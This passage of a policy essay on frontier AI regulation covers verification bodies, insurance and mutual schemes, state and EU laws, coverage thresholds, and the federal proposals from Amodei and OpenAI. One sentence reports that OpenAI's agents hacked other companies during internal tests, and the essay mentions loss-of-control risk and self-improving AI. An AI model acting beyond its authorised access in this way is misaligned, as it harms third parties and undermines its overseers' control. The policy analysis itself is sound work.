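| Virginia, SB 384 and HB 797 | Orders a study of verification bodies | Signed in April 2026 |
| Connecticut, HB 5222 | Creates a voluntary pilot | Passed by the legislature |
| Ohio, HB 628 | Would license verification bodies | Introduced |
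| US Congress, Great American AI Act | Would make large developers hire a licensed body twice a year | Draft published in June 2026 |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 together with AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire a verification body, and an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case in a lawsuit. A developer can therefore show its audit to a court, but victims can still sue.

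Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the agency has until January 2028 to publish its criteria and that the register isn't due until January 2029. Developers will probably have replaced their models several times by then. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that California would create its own rules before national and international standards were ready.

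The other states have done less. The Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426* only orders a commission to study the idea and, if the commission recommends going ahead, to consider licensing. It passed by votes of 84 to 14 and 40 to 0, which Fathom (2026) celebrated. According to Fathom, Connecticut's pilot would let verification bodies assess AI products against safety standards set by the state. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would create a licence for bodies that verify how companies reduce AI risks.

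The federal draft is closer to Hadfield and Clark's idea than to Ball's, because it would require developers to hire a verifier. A narrower House bill drawn from the draft also proposes audits (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, July 2026). So far, legislators have liked private verifiers much more than the immunity meant to persuade developers to use them.

### Lenient certifiers

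Besides objecting to the immunity, the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that certifiers might compete for business by lowering their standards. Developers would rather pay for an easy audit than a hard one, so a certifier that fails a client may lose it. The problem is worse when there are few developers, because each client makes up a larger share of a certifier's business. A certifier with only two clients could lose half its business by failing one.

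Under Ball's proposal, the commission can revoke a certifier's licence if one client's model causes major harm because of poor oversight, and all the certifier's clients then lose their protection. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax.

Whether this is enough depends on how likely revocation is. Suppose a lax certifier saves a developer $200 million a year compared with a strict one, and revocation would cost the developer a year of protection worth $1 billion. The developer does better with the lax certifier unless that choice adds more than 20 percentage points to the yearly chance of revocation. A commission that waited for a disaster would hardly ever revoke a licence, so it would have to inspect the certifiers' work itself. It might also hesitate if revocation would expose most of the country's leading developers to lawsuits at once.

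California's law is more modest. It lets a developer pay a verification body at market rates, as long as the pay doesn't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the verification body and can choose a different one next time.

The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Later in the experiment, they also paid these auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a false pass than auditors under the usual system, and the factories they audited cut their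 pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. Measuring smoke is also much easier than measuring whether a model would deceive its users. Still, the experiment suggests that certifiers can be honest if the companies they judge don't choose or pay them. A regulatory market would lose much of its competition under that arrangement, because developers could no longer shop for a cheaper regulator.

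### Insuring against catastrophe

Unlike a certifier, an insurer loses money when it misjudges a client, which gives it a reason to be strict. It can charge careless developers more, inspect them before it sells a policy and refuse those that won't improve. American insurers have inspected steam boilers this way since the 1860s. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous, and no single explosion could bankrupt a large insurer.

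Insurance depends on having many customers who are unlikely to make claims at the same time. Suppose 10,000 businesses use AI, and each has a separate 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim this year. The insurer expects to pay $100 million and will almost never pay more than $130 million. Now suppose all 10,000 use the same model, and there is a 1 percent chance that one flaw in it leads them all to make $1 million claims. The insurer still expects to pay $100 million on average, but needs $10 billion available in case the flaw appears. Insurance therefore works better when businesses use models from many independent developers.

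A catastrophe caused by a frontier developer is much harder to insure. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance each year of a $100 billion claim. The expected claim is $100 million a year, but the insurer has to keep $100 billion in reserve. If investors want an extra 3 percent a year for tying up that money, the reserve costs $3 billion a year, thirty times the expected claim. A $10 trillion claim would be more than ten times the combined capital of all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers.

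Nobody knows the right probability either. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts estimated on average a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. An insurer who put the chance at 1 percent would charge less than a twentieth as much for the same cover. Insurers usually respond to such uncertainty by charging more or leaving the market. According to Ball, unpredictable court awards in the 1980s left vaccine and aircraft makers, among others, unable to afford insurance or sometimes even to find it.

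A law could require developers to buy insurance, but an insurer can run out of money too. If it has $50 billion, it has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $50 billion or $10 trillion. Compulsory insurance would mostly help with medium-sized harms, especially from small developers that couldn't pay for them on their own.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Cristian Trout, 2024) proposes making the government the insurer. Each developer would pay a compulsory fee based on the danger it posed, as judged by experts, including the developers themselves. The fees would help fund safety research. In the example of the $10 trillion harm, a developer would pay about $10 billion a year instead of expecting to pay $1 billion, so it would have good reason to buy the $3 billion precaution. This works with any number of developers, because each pays before anything goes wrong. But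 the fees depend heavily on which experts the government asks, and developers would lobby over the estimates.

### A mutual for AI developers

In a mutual, the customers own the insurer. If the leading developers formed one, each would lose money when another had an accident, so they would have a reason to police one another.

Suppose five developers, each worth $1 trillion, agreed to cover one another's losses without limit. After the $10 trillion disaster, victims could collect $5 trillion instead of $1 trillion, so the group would take half of the harm into account rather than a tenth. The precaution that halves one member's risk would now save the group $2.5 billion, nearly enough to justify its $3 billion cost. But few companies would risk everything on a rival's competence. If each limited its contribution to another member's losses to $50 billion, victims could collect $1.2 trillion,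 only $200 billion more than without the agreement.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to share the cost of a major accident. Operators buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute up to roughly $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The law limits the operators' liability to that amount. Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than ten times as much, so the pool would cover only a small part of an accident on that scale.

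The nuclear industry's system of mutual inspection is more impressive. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident, because they feared that another accident anywhere would put them all out of business. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Teams that include staff from other utilities inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The chief executives see one another's grades at a private meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer for property damage considers the grades when it sets premiums.

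INPO's power had limits. It warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987, the federal regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and the top executives soon left. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel, damage that INPO and the regulator had both missed for years.

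American reactors ran at under 60 percent of their capacity in 1980 and at about 90 percent in the 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but regulation also became stricter and many plants changed owners, so nobody can say how much.

The chemical industry's attempt was weaker. After a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the industry created Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes. The American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. At first, companies mostly reported on their own progress, and the association didn't expel those that fell short.

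In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, reduced their toxic emissions no faster than other chemical companies, and possibly more slowly. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found that members' plants polluted about 16 percent more than comparable plants, but in a separate study they found that membership greatly reduced accidents. An accident at one company damages the whole industry's reputation and costs that company a great deal, whereas steady pollution is easier to overlook. AI developers might likewise cooperate well to prevent embarrassing incidents, but less well on dangers that the public can't see.

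The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) began with more than fifty utilities, so mutual policing can work in a large group. Its inspections, its link to insurance and the regulator's power to close a plant seem to have mattered more than its size. But most utilities had their own territories and lost nothing by showing other utilities how they ran their reactors. In a similar body, AI developers would be showing their methods to direct competitors, so they would need independent inspectors and probably some protection from competition law.

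A mutual insurer owned by AI developers could monitor its members more easily if there were few of them, but it would then have fewer contributors to pay claims. With five members, a $16 billion fund like the nuclear industry's would require $3.2 billion from each, which the leading developers could probably raise. The fund would cover a serious cyberattack but not the catastrophes that worry the industry most. The mutual would also have no power over developers that didn't join, and the least careful developers would have the most reason to stay out because they would have the most to lose from inspection.

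## Laws that bind every developer

A law can bind careless developers that would never join a mutual insurer or invite inspectors in. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei giving this reason for wanting a law. Even if most frontier companies operated safely, he wrote, "the defection of one company" could put the public at risk.

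### A legal minimum and a licence

A legal minimum sets duties that every developer must meet but lets each choose its own methods. Suppose a precaution costs $200 million a year, and customers worth another $500 million leave for rivals that skip it and release sooner. A developer that takes the precaution alone loses $700 million. If a law makes everyone take it, each developer pays the $200 million and keeps its customers. Boards, evaluators, insurers and courts keep their roles under such a law.

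The law provides this relief only up to the minimum it sets. A developer that does more than the minimum still loses customers to competitors that don't, so a low minimum leaves most of the race in place.

Under licensing, a developer needs the state's permission for each model, as a drug company does for each drug. Officials can stop a dangerous model before it hurts anyone, but they have to understand it about as well as its developer does. A mistaken approval also applies to the whole country. OpenAI publicly supported licensing in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

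Officials can also use a veto arbitrarily. When the US government cut off foreign access to Fable 5 in June 2026, it had no settled procedure for judging whether a model was too dangerous to sell.

### The rules in force

California's first attempt was stricter than its present law. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and would have let the state sue them for catastrophic harm caused by carelessness. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which put more weight on transparency. State bills then also shifted toward transparency and put less emphasis on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom signed the lighter SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026).

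New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
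| Whom it covers | Developers that train a model with over 10^26 operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers above both of California's thresholds | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or of smaller ones that the Commission designates |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assess and reduce serious risks, and secure the model |
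| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | Expected under the code, with exceptions |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
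| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |

The European rules also cover more kinds of harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. CSIS notes that the EU adds large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights.

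The largest fine under California's SB 53 is roughly equal to eleven minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If Anthropic's sales stayed at that level for a year, the largest European fine it could face would be about $1.4 billion. A developer that saved hundreds of millions of dollars by ignoring SB 53 would hardly notice the fine, though it might worry about its reputation and about giving evidence to people who sue it.

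Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that SB 53 relies on disclosure rather than limits on what a model can do. This gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks, because promising more gives the attorney general more to enforce. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover, but a company can cover them with weak promises.

Earlier drafts of both state laws required outside evaluation, but legislators removed that requirement. Illinois has since passed SB 315, which requires outside audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts California, New York and Illinois as the three states with frontier laws, and argues that mandatory transparency is the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

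### Computing power or company size

A law for frontier developers has to define which developers it covers. SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and legislators later added a requirement that the training cost at least $100 million. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the amount of computing power used in training is becoming a poor guide to danger.

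Shortly before the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers. Its smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Such models also improve when they get more time to think, which uses computing power after training. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually covers models that pose no special danger.

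Training is also hard to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count failed runs, or the computing power that generated artificial training data. Suppose the first stage of training uses 9 × 10^25 operations, and later stages, which make up 15 percent of the total, bring it to about 1.06 × 10^26. The model is above the threshold in California, which counts the later stages, but would be below it in a state that counted only the first. Developers would have a reason to arrange their training around such definitions, and regulators would have to spend time checking.

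Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power. They estimated in 2025 that five to ten American companies were building frontier systems. Once a company's spending passed the threshold, the law could cover everything it did, including how it protected research secrets and guarded its safety systems against sabotage by staff. The law could also cover models still in training, when dangerous abilities are likely to emerge but are hard to measure.

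The choice of measure determines who escapes, as three invented developers show.

| Developer | Training threshold | Revenue threshold | Research spending threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company with a small but very capable model | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Well-funded start-up with an enormous training run and no sales | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Small company with a cheap but dangerous model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

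A spending threshold works well while dangerous models remain expensive to build. If they become cheap, a regulator will need something like the EU's power to designate individual models, which Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* describes as a case-by-case judgement of their capabilities. SB 53 bases its duties on both training compute and revenue, so a frontier start-up with no sales would have some duties but wouldn't have to publish a safety framework.

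### How many safety arguments a regulator can read

A regulator can give every developer the same list of tests, or it can ask each one to argue, with evidence, that its model is safe enough. Engineers call such an argument a safety case. Safety cases suit a new technology because reviewers can ask about the dangers of each model, including ones nobody had thought of when the law passed.

The number of developers affects which method is cheaper. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow showed in 1992 that detailed rules are expensive to write but cheap to apply, while general standards are the opposite. To use invented numbers, suppose that writing and updating detailed tests costs $50 million a year, plus $1 million to check each developer. Reviewing safety cases costs $10 million per developer, with no tests to write or update.

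| Developers | Common list of tests | Individual safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $53 million | $30 million |
| 5 | $55 million | $50 million |
| 10 | $60 million | $100 million |
| 50 | $100 million | $500 million |

Reviewing safety cases is probably harder than its financial cost suggests, because few people can judge one for a frontier model. A regulator overseeing fifty developers could require safety cases only from the few most advanced and hold the others to the list of requirements. It would then have to notice when one of the others caught up.

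### How rules can protect the largest companies

Compliance that costs $20 million a year takes 0.05 percent of revenue for a developer with $40 billion in revenue, but 20 percent for one with $100 million. Legislators usually respond by exempting small companies. According to an article in Lawfare, Amodei also wants to spare young companies that aren't working at the frontier.

Even with exemptions, established companies keep some advantages. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. A newcomer with a different approach to safety would have to produce documents designed around the older companies' methods. Licensing also puts the newcomer at a disadvantage, because it must wait for approval while its rivals' earlier models are already on sale.

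A law that limits how fast developers can advance could protect the leaders most. If every developer had to move at the same slow pace, the company in front would stay there for as long as the law lasted. A cap on how capable the best model could be at any given time would instead let the others catch up. Companies might then compete harder once the cap rose, but the law would not preserve any company's lead.

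Entrenchment may not make AI less safe, since most of the formal models predict that developers take more care when they have fewer competitors. But a company that owes its position to regulation has more money and more reason to influence the regulator.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's proposals have become much stricter since 2025, when he supported transparency laws because the dangers were still too uncertain to regulate precisely. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he argued that the cyber capabilities of Mythos had ended that uncertainty. He compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed letting the government block the release of any model that failed safety tests. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Anthropic (2026) published a framework for legislators the same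 month and said it was more confident in some parts than others.

By the end of November, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as release. His five principles are:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model. Officials can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk, but only through a defined procedure.
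3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** The law prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps by making developers wait before they use a much stronger model to build its successor.
5. **Pacing.** The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The principles combine a legal minimum with elements of licensing. The extension to training matters because a power to block releases wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's 2026 incident.

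A waiting period before developers can use a new model would slow them more as research speeds up. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research, and its developer needs 90 days at the new speed to build the next model. During a 14-day wait, the developer keeps using the old model and does 7 days' worth of the work, so the wait adds only 7 days, or 8 percent. Now suppose a later model makes research ten times as fast as its predecessor did, and building the next model with it takes 10 days. The developer would do only 1.4 days' worth of the work during the wait and would finish after 22.6 days instead of 10. A rule that hardly affects developers today could therefore cut their speed by more than half when progress is fastest.

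The law would have to define what counts as a much stronger model, or a developer could avoid the wait by introducing many slightly better ones. Someone would also have to check which model the researchers were using. Embedded evaluators could do this from internal records.

Limiting how fast the whole industry advances would be harder to put into law. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method of analysis. A court would need a more settled measure before it could punish a company for advancing too fast.

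Amodei would let states go further than federal law in most areas, and Mowshowitz quotes him as wanting federal rules to be "a floor rather than a ceiling". Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for careless harm even when they obeyed the regulations. Under Ball's certification scheme, by contrast, compliance would protect them from some lawsuits.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) appeared on 2 June, three months before Altman endorsed slowing frontier AI development. It proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress adopts rules that California, New York and Illinois have tried. Developers would have to assess severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, secure unreleased models against theft, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and hire an independent auditor every year.

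The blueprint would also expand the role of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would need its evaluation before release. It could recommend changes but couldn't block a release.

| | Amodei, November 2026 | OpenAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
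| Testing before release | Mandatory | Mandatory once CAISI is ready |
| Power to block a model | Yes, including training and internal use | No |
| Limit on speed | Yes | None proposed, but governments should decide on the pace |
| State frontier laws | Remain, and may be stricter in most areas | Replaced by the federal law |
| Liability | Unchanged by compliance | No blanket protection |

If CAISI missed a legal deadline for an evaluation, the developer could release the model without penalty. The deadline would keep a slow agency from delaying a harmless product, but it would also let Congress weaken the law by underfunding the agency.

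OpenAI's duty to report incidents covers "deployed models". Read literally, it wouldn't clearly have covered OpenAI's own agents when they hacked other companies during internal tests that summer. But the blueprint calls for periodic outside assessments of powerful models in internal use, which might have found the problem, though perhaps months later.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that OpenAI lists steps that must happen in sequence without saying what each one depends on. The order matters most for state laws. OpenAI wants Congress to override them only after a comprehensive federal framework is in place. If a federal law overrode them as soon as it passed, and reliable tests took two more years to develop, developers would have weaker duties during those two years than they have now.

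### Federal pre-emption

Congress can pre-empt, or override, state laws with federal ones. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on state AI legislation but dropped it. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

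The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop models, but not from regulating how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would face the twice-yearly audits, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), one of the draft's two sponsors, explains that state attorneys general could also enforce the federal standard, so enforcement wouldn't depend on Washington alone. Under a president who opposes regulation, state enforcement could matter more than the exact wording of the duties.

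The draft would also give CAISI $100 million a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Anthropic spent more than that on computing power every two days in the second quarter of 2026.

The sponsors introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. No federal law has yet replaced the state rules.

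### Too strict or too weak

Amodei's June essay includes some of the best arguments against strict regulation. Regulators often lack the information they need, and legislating too early can create pointless work while missing the real dangers. He thinks the evidence is now strong enough to act, but few others have taken up his proposals. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

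The information problem is a better argument against detailed rules than against testing, because testing provides information. It also counts somewhat against letting officials block models, because officials who don't understand a model may block a safe one, or approve a dangerous one and so make it look safe.

Others find the proposals too weak. A safety group told Roll Call that the Great American AI Act did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation objects, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that the later bill would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. Adding a reporting channel would be easy and could matter a great deal, since employees often know about a problem long before an auditor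 visits.

Mowshowitz would accept at most very narrow federal pre-emption of state rules for frontier AI. He agrees with Amodei that liability should remain but isn't enough on its own. Strict state laws would pressure Congress to act, because developers would rather follow one federal law than several conflicting state ones.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, said AI would be a top priority. Before the election, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee had already published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, and on the same day a House Democrat released a draft to make it easier to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

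Winning both houses doesn't let a party make law alone. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation and that a bipartisan approach was possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful, because Republicans had seen how their inaction hurt them with voters.

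A compromise might combine outside audits, which the FRONTIER Act's sponsors in both parties already support, with some limit on state laws. A speed limit or a power to block training would be much harder to pass. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but thinks they could lead to a federal standard.

Bills that haven't passed lapse when the old Congress ends on 3 January, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to introduce it again. New York's law is due to take effect on 1 January.
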